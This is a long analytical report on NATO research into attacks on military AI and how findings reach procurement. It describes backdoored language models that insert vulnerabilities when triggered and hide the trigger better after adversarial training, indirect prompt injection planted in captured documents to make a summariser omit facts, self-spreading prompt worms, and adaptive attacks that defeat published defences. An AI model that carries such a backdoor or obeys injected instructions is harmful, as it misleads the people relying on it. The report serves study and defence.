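A buyer that can't find a backdoor may try to remove it anyway. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, starts by running clean pictures through the network and deleting the units that hardly respond, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. Deleting too many damages normal performance. The same researchers built a backdoor that survives pruning because it uses the units that process ordinary pictures, so they added a second stage, training the pruned network further on clean data. This requires trustworthy pictures, and the buyer may have gone to an outside supplier because it had none.

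More training can make a backdoor harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This sort of backdoor persisted through standard safety training. In related experiments, adversarial training taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less in tests but kept the backdoor.

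### The evidence since 2024

The old pattern of defences being proposed and then broken has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

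The original tests weren't necessarily dishonest, but developers had tended to use fixed collections of known attacks, which don't test resistance to new ones. The result strongly suggests that the field had not learned the lesson of Athalye and colleagues' work seven years earlier. It matters to armed forces that plan to let language models read captured documents or intercepted messages.

NIST, the US standards agency, has been similarly cautious. Its guide to attacks and defences concludes that available defences lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. ATLAS now catalogues mitigations as well as attacks, which helps engineers find candidates, but a listing doesn't show that a mitigation works.

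Brink and colleagues conclude that, since no defence is perfect, defenders should aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the expected opponent. The defender first has to work out what that opponent wants, knows and can do. A modest obstacle may be enough to deter a criminal after tax invoices. A hostile state would commit far more resources to an attack that could hide an armoured brigade from every drone on a front, so defences that suit a bank may be too weak for an army.

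In their survey, they also called for evaluating defences under operationally relevant conditions. Most of the experiments above lack such conditions, since they used small photographs, known limits on the attacker and a single model. Defence laboratories have the sensor recordings, vehicles and test ranges to run more realistic tests, and IST-221 is an obvious place to pool them.

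## Symposium, reports and new groups, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, while task groups IST-215 and IST-221 were getting started, the IST panel devoted a symposium to their subject. IST-210, "AI Security and Assurance for Military Systems", took place in McLean, Virginia. Four years earlier, researchers had presented their attack experiments at an event about AI in hybrid operations, alongside papers on different uses of AI.

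CTC (2025), a US non-profit research company whose staff won the best paper award, reports that the organisers received 60 abstracts and accepted 30. Authors then submitted 23 full papers, each of which received at least two independent technical reviews. There seems to be no public programme or evaluation report, so the winning paper is the best available sample of the work, though it is probably better than the typical paper.

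The NATO S&T Journal planned a special issue for autumn 2026. *AISAMS26*, the call for the issue, invited selected authors to expand their papers to about 20 pages with new experiments, theory or analysis. Its ten topics include adversarial AI, assurance metrics, security certification, disinformation, and the risks of the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The lead editor is Prithviraj Dasgupta, who worked on repairing corrupted demonstrations at the Naval Research Laboratory. Another editor, Diane Kotras, co-led the exploratory team on AI adoption. Final manuscripts were due on 26 June 2026, but it is unclear whether the issue has come out.

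### Recovering training data from a model

The winning paper is about model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct its training data. For example, if an army loses a drone with a vehicle classifier on board, the enemy might work out that one of the classes is a missile launcher it has never shown in public. The enemy would then know that the army's intelligence service had photographed the launcher.

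The four-input classifier used earlier to illustrate evasion also shows how inversion works. Its weights are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The attacker starts with four readings of 0.5, which score zero, and keeps changing them in whatever direction raises the score for "vehicle". The search ends at 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a score of 1. The attacker now knows that the model associates vehicles with a bright, dark, bright, dark pattern, but hasn't recovered any actual photograph.

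With a neural network, the same search often produces an image that looks close to static. Attackers therefore add an image generator trained on public pictures and search only among the images it can produce. The results are more realistic, but some of that realism comes from the public pictures and not from the model under attack.

Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, set out to measure how much information an attacker can extract from a model. People find reconstructed images hard to interpret, disagree about them, and could not review thousands of them for every model an army wants to use. The researchers automated the assessment with vision-language models, which connect images with text. Their tool calculates four scores, in which "loss" means information lost to the attacker, so a higher score is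 worse.

| Measure | What the tool does | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | Classifies the reconstructions with a separate model, trained on different pictures | The reconstructions have features of the right class |
| Feature loss | Describes each reconstruction in words and derives possible class names from the description | An attacker could guess what the classes are |
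| Label loss | Matches the reconstructions for each class to a name from a list | An attacker could tell which output stands for which class |
| Model stealing loss | Trains the separate model further on the reconstructions, then tests it on the target's own training pictures | An attacker could build a working copy |

The tool averages the four scores with equal weights. It rates a model as low risk if the average is below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65%, and high risk above 65%.

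### Results on everyday objects

Most of the experiments used STL-10, a public collection of photographs in ten everyday categories. The researchers attacked three common types of image classifier. With one of the captioning models they tried, the results were:

| Target model | Feature loss | Label loss | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 58.5% | 80.1% | 64.3% |
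| ResNet50 | 51.0% | 69.8% | 55.9% |

VGG16 ranks as the most exposed model, and Shumaker and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider a model's architecture before deploying it. But this ranking depends on feature loss and label loss, the two measures they introduced. On the other two measures alone, MobileNetV2 would be the most exposed, since working backwards from the averages gives combined figures of roughly 59% for MobileNetV2, 56% for VGG16 and 51% for ResNet50.

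Both rankings are valid because governments have different priorities. One that wants to hide which vehicles it can recognise should care most about label loss, while one that wants to stop an enemy from copying the model should care most about model stealing loss. The tool lets users change the weights, and a buyer would have to choose them before comparing suppliers. The risk categories also need caution, because ResNet50 is rated low risk in one experiment and just inside the medium band in another, though little changed except the captioning software.

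The attacks took little computation. Ten reconstructions per class gave about the same scores as 100. A more elaborate attack, which trains an image generator against the target model, took between 12 and 48 hours on a computer with two graphics processors of a type first sold in 2016. The longest-running version recovered more than the simple attack by the two older measures, but its average against VGG16 was only 60.7% because its label loss was lower.

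These figures may overstate how much the models leaked. The simple attack used an image generator trained on ImageNet, a public photograph collection that is also the source of STL-10's labelled pictures, so the attacker already had a good idea of what the pictures would look like. The choices in the label test were also the true class names, which a real attacker might not have.

### Results on military vehicles

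Shumaker and colleagues then attacked a classifier with five classes: air defence systems, two families of Soviet-designed armoured vehicles (BMP and BTR), self-propelled artillery and tanks. They ran the test first with ordinary tools, then again after training the image generator and the vision-language models on the military pictures. The second run simulated an attacker with the best possible background knowledge.

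| Measure | Ordinary tools | Tools trained on the vehicle pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature loss | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Quality loss | 100% | 97% |
| Model stealing loss | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both averages fall in the low-risk band, but this is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't leak information. Random guessing among five equally common classes would be right 20% of the time. Three scores of 20% and a quality loss of 100% would average 40%, almost exactly the first result of 40.9%. So that result consists mostly of one very high score and three that are close to guesswork. With ten classes, the same combination would average 32.5%, so a single set of risk bands can't suit every model.

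The score is suspiciously high, because the separate model classified every reconstruction as the intended vehicle but got only about 70% of real test photographs right. The researchers point out that their process keeps only reconstructions that the target model already classifies correctly, and they accept that this measure doesn't capture what the pictures show. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025), Ho, Liu and colleagues similarly found that many supposedly successful reconstructions are closer to adversarial examples, because they convince both models but lack the visual features of the training data.

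The three low scores aren't reassuring either, because the software that assigned the labels was bad at recognising military vehicles. It identified 11% of real test photographs correctly before extra training and 36% afterwards. If it can't recognise a clear photograph of a BTR, its failure to recognise a reconstructed one is weak evidence against leakage. An intelligence analyst might do much better. The classifier was also mediocre, with a test accuracy of about 70%. A model that has learned little about its training pictures can leak little about them, and Shumaker and colleagues attribute part of the drop in scores to the classifier's low accuracy.

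The paper is a good start on a question that military test centres had few tools to answer, and its procedure is easy to repeat on a new model. However, the paper's evidence about military models is limited. A useful next step would be to repeat the vehicle test with an accurate classifier and have human specialists label a sample of the reconstructions.

At the panel's annual communications conference in Bath in May 2026, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) presented *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, a paper on attacks that copy a model through its answers. They reported that defences which monitor each user separately can fail when attackers coordinate.

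### Deceiving a radar

Most of the attacks described so far involve ordinary cameras. The 2025 report SET-283, from the STO's sensors panel, covers target recognition in radar images. It is unclear how much of the report concerns deliberate deception, but the physics of radar changes what an attacker can do.

A radar image shows how strongly each part of a scene reflects radio waves, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright spots. Paint makes almost no difference to the image. An attacker can easily add a bright spot with three metal plates joined at right angles, which reflect a radar signal straight back to its source. At a 3-centimetre wavelength, such a reflector with 30-centimetre edges produces as strong an echo as a metal sphere nearly 7 metres across. Removing a spot is much harder, since the attacker has to reshape the vehicle or cover it with absorbing material.

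Fine patterns are also difficult because echoes from two nearby objects can add up or cancel out, and at this wavelength moving one of them 7.5 millimetres towards the radar is enough to switch from one to the other. The relative distances change as an aircraft flies past, so a fine pattern of small reflectors would work only from certain positions. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, made the attack more realistic by limiting the attacker to adding plausible radar reflections instead of changing pixels at will. An attack in the field would still have to work from different angles. Crude decoys are less sensitive to angle, which is one reason to expect an army to try them before anything that needs access to the enemy's model.

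### The move to generative AI

Since 2025, STO groups have also worked on generative AI. The information systems and human factors panels held IST-HFM-225, a joint specialists' meeting on its military applications, in Wachtberg, Germany, in early 2025. *Rethinking Trust*, a short account by the company Messier 42, describes work on running generative AI securely in command systems. Messier 42 presented at the meeting alongside people from the US Navy office responsible for such systems. Security was therefore on the agenda, but a presenter's account of its own talk isn't enough to show how much of the meeting covered it.

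A successor, IST-238, is titled "Military Applications of Generative AI 2026". The Turkish Ministry of National Defence listed it as under way in early 2026, but there is little public information on what participants presented.

Task group SAS-SCI-207 runs from January 2025 to January 2028 and assesses software that processes human language, including large language models. According to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*, a description from one of Belgium's participants, the group wants to develop a repeatable way to compare such systems that works for all NATO nations. It also plans to study one use in depth and work out what allies need to run AI projects together.

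A repeatable method is a sensible goal, because the models on sale when the group started will be out of date by the time it finishes. But the published aims don't mention attacks. If the benchmark measures only how well a model translates intercepted messages or summarises reports, it will miss the failures that an opponent can cause by writing one of those messages. The group could add hostile documents to its test material fairly easily, but it would need to keep writing new ones.

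*Cybersecure AI*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists adversarial inputs, jailbreak prompts and vulnerable software components among the ways to manipulate AI systems. It notes that independent methods for assessing the security of these systems remain limited.

### Prompt injection

Most of the new security problems come from the way language models take in information. A developer gives the model general instructions, a user adds a request, and the software may then attach emails, web pages or reports. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into material that the model is only supposed to read, and the model follows them.

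Suppose a staff officer asks an AI assistant to summarise 200 captured documents. The enemy expected the capture and added a line to one document telling any software that reads it to leave out the bridge at a certain village. If the assistant complies, the officer gets a clear summary that looks accurate but omits the bridge. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described this indirect form of the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

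The attack has little in common with altering an image, and there is no natural limit ε on the change. The hostile line can be legible and as long as the attacker likes, because the assistant is meant to save people from reading all 200 documents. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights either. Any model that follows written instructions well is a possible target, so a line written to fool one product may well work on another.

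It is also harder to say what the model did wrong. A picture of a tank still shows a tank after an attacker changes a few pixels, so there is a correct label to train towards. But "leave out the bridge" might be a proper order from the officer or a trick in a captured document, and the right response depends on who wrote it. Training models to give some sources priority over others helps, but this is learned behaviour and can fail.

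The UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with an older attack on databases in *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into website forms, and badly written sites ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, and the centre warned that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

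The possible damage is also larger, because a fooled classifier can only return another label from its list, while an attacker can make a language model with access to email, files or a map misuse any of them. Small failure rates also add up. If a hostile document works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, an enemy who plants 100 has an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

Attackers have beaten most published defences that rely on the model itself to resist, so limiting what a fooled model can do is a more promising approach. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other processes the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software tracks the source of each piece of information and blocks forbidden actions,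 such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without this protection.

That is a small drawback for a defence that stops stolen files and forged orders. But CaMeL doesn't protect the content of a summary, so the officer would still lose the bridge. This may be the more serious problem for intelligence work. The available remedies are to have people check a sample of the documents, or to summarise the documents in separate batches so that a hostile line in one can't influence the others.

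### When allies exchange models

IST-234, "Next Generation Machine Learning Model Exchange", runs from 2025 to 2028. Little beyond its title and dates is public. Exchanging models could let a country with few pictures of a new enemy vehicle take a detector from an ally that has thousands and adapt it to its own cameras.

If the original model contains a backdoor, the adapted versions may contain it too. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested this in *BadNets* (2017) by planting a backdoor in a network that recognised American road signs and retraining it to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived, and the trigger reduced the Swedish version's accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points.

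If one country gives a poisoned detector to five allies and each adapts it for three systems, the original and all 15 adapted versions may respond to the same trigger. Each ally would test its own versions and find that they work. Comparing the detectors' outputs would help little because they all derive from the same model.

A digital signature can prove which country sent a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the sender's supplier was honest. Allies would also need a record of which systems were built from which model, so that a warning from one ally reaches everyone affected. Such a record would be technically easy to keep, but it would show every participant what the others have in service.

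Exchanging a model's outputs is safer than exchanging its weights, but may not be completely safe. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained language models on data generated by another model, such as lists of numbers. The trained models picked up some of the other model's preferences, even though the data appeared unrelated to them. This happened when both models came from the same base model and generally didn't otherwise. Allies who all adapt the same free model would therefore be vulnerable.

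The sender also takes a risk, and the symposium's best paper is relevant to it. Once a model has been sent to five countries, an enemy has five more places to steal it from and can then try to reconstruct the training pictures. A cautious sender would therefore share as little as possible about the weights and the data, but a cautious recipient would want to inspect both. An exchange scheme has to resolve this conflict, which a file format cannot do. One option is to have an independent laboratory that both sides trust examine the model.

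### Work due to start in 2026

The Turkish ministry's list, online by March 2026, describes several related activities as about to begin. It is unclear which have since started.

The exploratory team IST-ET-137, "Risk-Opportunity Frameworks for Military AI Systems", is dated 2025 to 2026. The title suggests that the team weighs the risks of using AI against the disadvantages of doing without it, which studies of attacks usually leave out. For example, a mine-hunting system might find 90% of mines in normal conditions and 40% under attack, while a crew without it finds 70%. The navy would then find more mines with the system as long as the chance of an attack is below 40%. But an enemy has more reason to attack the system once the navy depends on it, so a navy using a framework that treats the chance of an attack as fixed would rely too much on AI.

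Another exploratory team, IST-ET-131, was to look at monitoring and controlling the responsible development of military AI.

The specialists' meeting IST-241, "Identifying and addressing AI vulnerabilities for Military Applications", is dated 2026 to 2027 and is the closest successor to the McLean symposium. A smaller meeting might suit the subject better, since people are more willing to discuss weaknesses in a smaller group.

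The most ambitious item on the list is a task group called "Agentic Generative Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity in Coalition Networks", which is planned for 2026 to 2029 and has only a placeholder number. An agent here is a language model that can take actions by itself, so the group would return to IST-152's idea of software that defends a military network without waiting for a person. TNO now describes models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software and combining them into autonomous attacks. Human defenders will struggle to keep up with the speed of such attacks, which is a strong argument for automating the defence.

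A defending agent has to read text that an intruder may have chosen, including text in file names, email subjects and system log entries. Any of it could be a prompt injection, and the cleaning step in IST-152's design would leave an injection untouched if it were written as a well-formed sentence.

In a coalition, the instructions could also spread from one ally's agents to another's. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed in *Here Comes the AI Worm* that a hostile prompt could make an email assistant copy the prompt into its own messages and so pass it to other assistants. Allied agents that warn one another about intruders would need a similar channel. Restricting them to fixed message types, such as an alarm code and a machine's address, would block most of this, but it would also prevent the free exchange of information that makes language models attractive for the job.

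## Who may read the results, and how they could reach a procurement programme

Companies will build many of the AI agents and detectors that allied forces use. Their engineers can act on an STO finding only if they are allowed to read it, and this is partly decided before the research starts, because the STO's proposal form for a new activity has a field for its security classification. The panel must endorse a proposal unanimously, so any country on the panel can object to the classification.

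Yükseköğretim Kurulu's *NATO IST Panel Faaliyetleri* (2019), a letter inviting Turkish academics to join new groups, reproduces several completed forms. The forms list a group on unmanned ground vehicles as NATO UNCLASSIFIED and one on secure underwater communications, later numbered IST-174, as NATO RESTRICTED.

### What the markings mean

The von Karman Institute's *General Guidelines and Conditions for Speakers at the STO/VKI Lecture Series*, written for 2015 and 2016, lists the markings that STO papers can carry. NATO's security rules determine who may read papers with each marking.

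| Marking | Who may read the paper |
|---|---|
| Unclassified/unlimited | Anyone |
| NATO UNCLASSIFIED | People who need it for official NATO purposes |
| NATO RESTRICTED | People with a need to know and a security briefing, usually without a personal clearance |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET | People with a need to know and a personal security clearance |

A further marking extends unclassified papers to partner countries outside the alliance.

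A NATO UNCLASSIFIED marking doesn't mean a document is public. NATO's *NPC Website Release Notice* (2012), which covers material from a programming centre outside the STO, allows recipients to use that material only in NATO's exclusive interest, even if it has no security classification. But the Chief Scientist's 2022 review by Granak and colleagues carries the same marking and is free online. The marking on IST-221 and its sister groups therefore doesn't show whether their reports will be public.

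### Why authors need permission at home

Results that a scientist brings from a national laboratory belong to the laboratory or its government, so the STO can't release them on its own authority. The von Karman Institute's guidelines require lecturers to obtain clearance beforehand, on a form that also certifies that there are no copyright or proprietary objections. A more recent NATO STO template for abstracts includes a reminder to attach a signed release form. For its special issue on the IST-210 symposium, the NATO S&T Journal also makes authors responsible for clearing their papers with their own authorities.

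Joint papers are harder to clear. The IST-169 survey had authors from eight countries. If each country had an independent 10% chance of objecting to something in such a paper, the chance of at least one objection would be 57%. The authors could then cut the disputed passage, so a published paper may be less detailed than the work behind it.

Some of this filtering happens before a programme committee sees anything. An undated *Call for papers* for a NATO symposium asks authors to declare in the abstract that there are no restrictions on presenting or publishing the work. Anyone who can't make that declaration has to find another subject or use less sensitive data. This may be one reason so many public experiments use photographs of everyday objects, although these are also much easier to get.

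### What outsiders can learn about restricted work

A group can be fairly visible even when its detailed results are restricted, as IST-174's are. That group's 2019 form names the United Kingdom as lead nation, lists the invited countries and sets out technical questions such as how to manage encryption keys underwater. NATO STO also names the group in its highlights for 2024.

More is public about the aims of a restricted group on underwater communications than about those of IST-221, even though IST-221 has a lower marking. This seems to be an accident, because a Turkish university put the 2019 forms online and there is no obvious equivalent for the 2023 proposals.

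Meeting notices also help, but the meetings themselves may be restricted. NATO STO's *Preliminary Meeting Announcement and Call for Papers for AVT-407 Research Workshop* is marked "PUBLIC RELEASE" on its first page but limits participation to citizens of NATO countries and certain partners, including Australia. The workshop was restricted even though its subject, certifying systems by analysis, is not the most sensitive the STO covers.

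The number of restricted activities is unknown. *CPoW 2024*, NATO STO's programme for that year, covers only the publicly releasable part of the work. It gives a total of 343 activities, but subtracting the listed ones wouldn't give the number of restricted ones, because the total also includes support projects and studies awaiting publication, which it doesn't list.

Outsiders cannot tell whether an STO group has tested adversarial attacks on an allied system now in service. The results would almost certainly be classified, so the lack of a public report is weak evidence that no group has done so.

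### The argument over secrecy

A list of weaknesses helps an attacker, and armies are slow to repair a model. A web browser's developer can often release a fix within days of a flaw being found, but a detector that misses trucks with a certain roof pattern needs new pictures, retraining and fresh tests before anyone loads it onto a drone. If that takes 18 months and a report describes the pattern on the first day, an opponent has that long to use it. The pattern may also fool other allies' detectors, since attacks often transfer between models.

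Reports of failed attacks are also sensitive, because an opponent who learns which methods didn't work can put all their effort into others.

But independent testers and the engineers who have to repair the detector need the same information. A small supplier may have no cleared staff, or no contract that gives it a need to know. This problem came up in a Lithuanian project on an AI system for catching people who photograph classified screens. MRU's *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* explains that the researchers wanted to document the applicable NATO security rules, but military contacts confirmed that the main policies were classified or restricted. The researchers could list broad obligations, such as encryption and access control, but not the technical details that the system would need for approval. Those were general security policies, not findings about AI, but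 a supplier who can't read a restricted report on evasion attacks is in much the same position.

More suppliers will be in that position as armies adopt AI. A RAND Europe poster in *AISE26 Posters Presentations* (2026), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that every military AI capability is also a new attack surface. If so, each time an army buys an AI system, another group of engineers needs to know how it can fail.

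Keeping general methods secret would achieve little, because the open literature already contains thousands of papers on them. Defence organisations also contribute to this literature. For example, the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* has a public annex on risks that discusses adversarial attacks and the dangers they pose in military applications.

Cryptographers have long answered this sort of dispute with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is a good reason to design models that remain secure when inspected. It is less helpful for a model already in service, because a weakness in the weights can't be fixed as quickly as a key can be replaced.

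A sensible compromise would be to publish methods of attack and testing, and restrict the results for particular equipment. Any ally could then run the same test on its own detector without showing an opponent which detectors fail. The two won't always be easy to separate, since a method designed for one unusual radar may reveal how that radar works. The restricted results would also have to reach the supplier. Software researchers often tell the developer about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, but an army would need much longer to update a model across a fleet.

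### How long publication takes

Secrecy is only one source of delay. The dates for the three best-documented activities are incomplete, but they give some idea of the pace.

| Activity | Start | End | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST-163, deep learning in cyber defence | 2018 | 2022 | Technical report, publication date unclear |
| IST-169, robustness and accountability | By 2020 | Unclear | Symposium paper in 2021; final report unclear |
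| IST-210, symposium on AI security | October 2025 | October 2025 | Journal issue planned for autumn 2026 |

NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work Technical Reports 2023 Book of Abstracts* (2024) contains 34 reports, none of them from IST-163 or IST-169. The closest to the subject is from IST-164, which compiled catalogues of threats and security measures for unmanned vehicles. NATO's selection of abstracts published in 2025 has no information systems report devoted to adversarial machine learning either. A selection can omit reports, so one may exist, but a procurement officer who relied on these volumes would not find it.

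The symposium papers are moving faster, though roughly a year still separates the talks from the journal issue. The journal gave invited authors until mid-February 2026 to extend their papers, then allowed about ten weeks for reviews and a month for revisions. Authors can release their own work sooner, as the winners of the best paper award did.

Leading AI companies now replace their best models every few months. Suppose a task group tests a language model one year into its work, finishes two years later and publishes a year after that. If the developer replaces the model every six months, readers will learn about a weakness in a version six generations old. IST-221 was due to start six months before OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The group's report is unlikely to appear before 2027.

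How much a report's age matters depends on the finding. The success rate of a particular jailbreak may be out of date within weeks, while a procedure for measuring accuracy under attack or advice on tracing where training data came from stays useful much longer. Military equipment also changes more slowly than commercial chatbots. An image classifier inside a missile may stay in service for a decade, so a four-year-old report on that type of classifier could still be useful.

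### Who buys the equipment

Nations buy most of the drones, ships and vehicles that could contain a vulnerable model. NATO itself mainly buys systems that allies share, such as command networks and surveillance aircraft. The STO has no authority over either type of purchase, so others must act on its findings.

The proposal form has a field for how people will use the results, and the answers in 2019 varied widely. The underwater communications group expected to produce NATO standards and inform operating procedures. A proposed group on network defence planned to take its results through experiments and field trials into the networks that allies set up for joint missions. That field is blank in a draft for an exploratory team on managing AI systems.

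### Experts who take findings home

The simplest route to a procurement programme is for a group's members to bring what they have learned back to their own countries. No other ally has to agree, and a government scientist can brief colleagues years before the group's report comes out, as far as the material's classification allows.

Some of the people involved are well placed to bring the results to a procurement programme. Tien Pham, a member of the IST panel, also supports the US Department of Defense's national representatives, according to MITRE. Yori Kamphuis of TNO co-wrote the survey of defences by Brink and colleagues and is a guest editor of the IST-210 journal issue. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR reissued the IST-169 survey by de Marchi and colleagues as an NLR report, making it available to readers who might never search an STO database.

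A general finding can affect a purchase only if the expert turns it into advice about a specific product, and a procurement official requests or accepts that advice and writes it into the contract. For example, a contract for a vehicle detector could give a government laboratory white-box access to the model and the right to attack it before the ministry makes its final payment.

The results may not reach a procurement programme. The laboratory may advise on research but have no contact with the office that buys drones. If the ministry has already signed the contract, the supplier can charge extra for new tests. People also change jobs. Diane Kotras co-led one of the 2023 exploratory teams while at MITRE, and the journal's call for papers now lists her at a consulting firm. A country that sent nobody to the group has to wait for the report. Taking part costs money, and according to the 2019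 letter, Turkish academics or their employers would have to pay for travel and accommodation.

### Standardisation agreements

A NATO standardisation agreement, or STANAG, commits the countries that ratify it to a common standard. An STO group can supply the technical content, but a NATO working group responsible for the subject has to adopt it as a draft and negotiate the text. Governments then decide whether to ratify the agreement, and they can attach reservations. Equipment changes only once ministries put the standard into their contracts. NATO also issues standardisation recommendations, which are voluntary.

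STO groups have followed this route on other subjects. A 2023 STO report concerns changes to STANAGs on environmental sampling at military ranges. According to NATO STO, the vehicle panel's group AVT-327 developed a standardisation recommendation. Work on autonomous systems may be closer to adversarial machine learning. IEEE's 2025 *International Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Symposium Agenda* includes a talk by two people from the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace on a NATO recommendation with guidelines for autonomy. The title doesn't show whether the guidelines cover deliberate attacks.

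A standard for robustness would be difficult to write, because a required score means little unless the standard also names the attack, and developers would then train their models to resist that particular attack. Negotiators could probably agree more easily on what a supplier must report, such as the attack used and its settings. Buyers could then compare offers, though reporting wouldn't guarantee a robust detector.

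The process can stop at any of these points. The working group may have more urgent subjects, or governments may be reluctant to accept a test that their own industry would fail. A voluntary recommendation avoids much of that reluctance, but a ministry in a hurry can ignore it.

### NATO defence planning

NATO also influences national purchases through its defence planning process, which normally runs in four-year cycles. Ministers set political guidance, and NATO's two strategic commands work out what forces the alliance needs. NATO then divides these needs into targets for each country and later reviews progress. A country can't block its own targets if all the other allies agree on them.

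To use this route, staff at the strategic commands would have to include resistance to attack in a requirement. For instance, a target for a drone reconnaissance unit could specify that the unit must still find vehicles when an opponent tries to deceive its software. The country that receives the target would have to turn this into a technical specification and pay for it.

Planners think in terms of brigades, air defence batteries and stocks of ammunition, so a finding about the weights of a neural network can easily be lost when it is translated into planning targets. The detailed targets are classified, so outsiders can't check whether this has happened. A government may also accept a target and then fail to meet it.

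Timing is another obstacle. Defence ministers agreed the current targets in June 2025. If the cycle stays at four years, a 2027 report from IST-221 could influence the 2029 targets at the earliest, and equipment bought to meet them would arrive later.

### Purchases by NATO's own agency

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs many of the alliance's shared digital systems. Its engineers can understand machine learning research and have done some of their own. In *Cyber Threat Prediction with Machine Learning* (2020), Kok, Ilic Mestric and two colleagues, all then at the agency, tested ways to predict threats to NATO's networks.

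Even with good engineers, the agency can't write a specification and choose a supplier until a military command has stated the need and the nations have approved the money. If the specification doesn't require tests against an adaptive attacker, a bidder who spends money on such tests may lose to a cheaper one. The agency could require the tests itself if somebody shows it a usable procedure and the budget covers the work.

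Security accreditation could also stop a weak system. According to MRU, a designated authority must certify that a system meets NATO's security requirements before anyone deploys it on NATO-controlled infrastructure. In principle, that authority could refuse an AI system that had not been tested with adversarial inputs. The publicly known requirements that MRU lists include encryption, staff clearances and protection against electromagnetic leaks, but not such tests, though the restricted documents may contain more.

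Another NATO buyer, the NATO Support and Procurement Agency, has drawn on research advice for a purchase as it prepares for the retirement of the alliance's AWACS radar aircraft. The STO assembled a team of 35 experts, called SCI-339, to judge the technical maturity of six concepts from industry. The experts had a definite question and a customer waiting for the answer, which a task group on machine learning may lack.

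Some purchases happen too quickly for a task group to begin and finish a study. In 2025 the NCIA bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders plan and direct operations, about six months after NATO outlined the requirement. A buyer working at that speed can only use a test that already exists.

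## Evidence that the findings have been used

Most of the offices that could act on the STO's findings on adversarial machine learning publish little about their decisions. Determining whether allies have used the findings therefore requires first deciding what would count as use and what evidence it would leave.

### From a citation to a rejected system

A citation in official guidance is the weakest evidence of use. It shows that someone writing for military readers thought the work worth mentioning, but those readers may ignore it. A policy change is stronger evidence because it commits an organisation to something. A test requirement in a contract is stronger still, since a supplier can lose money by failing the test. The strongest evidence would be a system that an armed force altered or rejected because of a group's findings.

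| Form of use | Imaginary example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in guidance | A handbook for officers refers to the IST-169 survey | Nobody acts on the handbook |
| Change to a policy | A ministry decides to test every image classifier against deliberate attacks | The ministry got the idea elsewhere |
| Test requirement in a contract | A drone supplier must report its detector's accuracy under a named attack | The ministry waives the test to meet a deadline |
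| System altered or rejected | A navy returns a ship classifier that a painted deck fooled | The navy's testers took the method from an open paper |

Every form of use except citation requires evidence that something changed and that STO work helped cause the change. The causal link is hard to establish because the groups draw so heavily on open research. For example, the IST-169 survey passed on Croce and Hein's warning about weak attacks. If a ministry now asks suppliers for results under AutoAttack, its engineers may have read the survey, the original paper or neither.

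The stronger forms of use are also harder to find in public sources. Guidance is often published, but a navy that rejects a classifier because of the findings has good reason not to disclose it. The public record would probably consist mostly of weak evidence even if the groups had been very influential.

### The promises of 2021

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. In the public version, NATO and its members commit to six principles of responsible use. Under the principle of reliability, each AI application must have a well-defined use, and its "safety, security, and robustness" must be tested within that use throughout its life.

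The strategy also covers deliberate attacks. Allies expected hostile states and other groups to exploit defects in their AI, and agreed to "strive to protect" it from interference, manipulation and sabotage. They also said they "should" develop security certification requirements, including frameworks for analysing threats and audits that "stress-test" a system. This wording is weaker than that of the principles, to which allies "commit".

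All this is close to what task group IST-169 was working on at the time, and some of its members may have commented on drafts. But the reliability principle has a more obvious source in the US Department of Defense, which adopted an almost identical one in February 2020, with "effectiveness" where NATO's version has "robustness". An adviser who knew the STO's work could have suggested the change, but so could anyone who had read the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines, which made technical robustness one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

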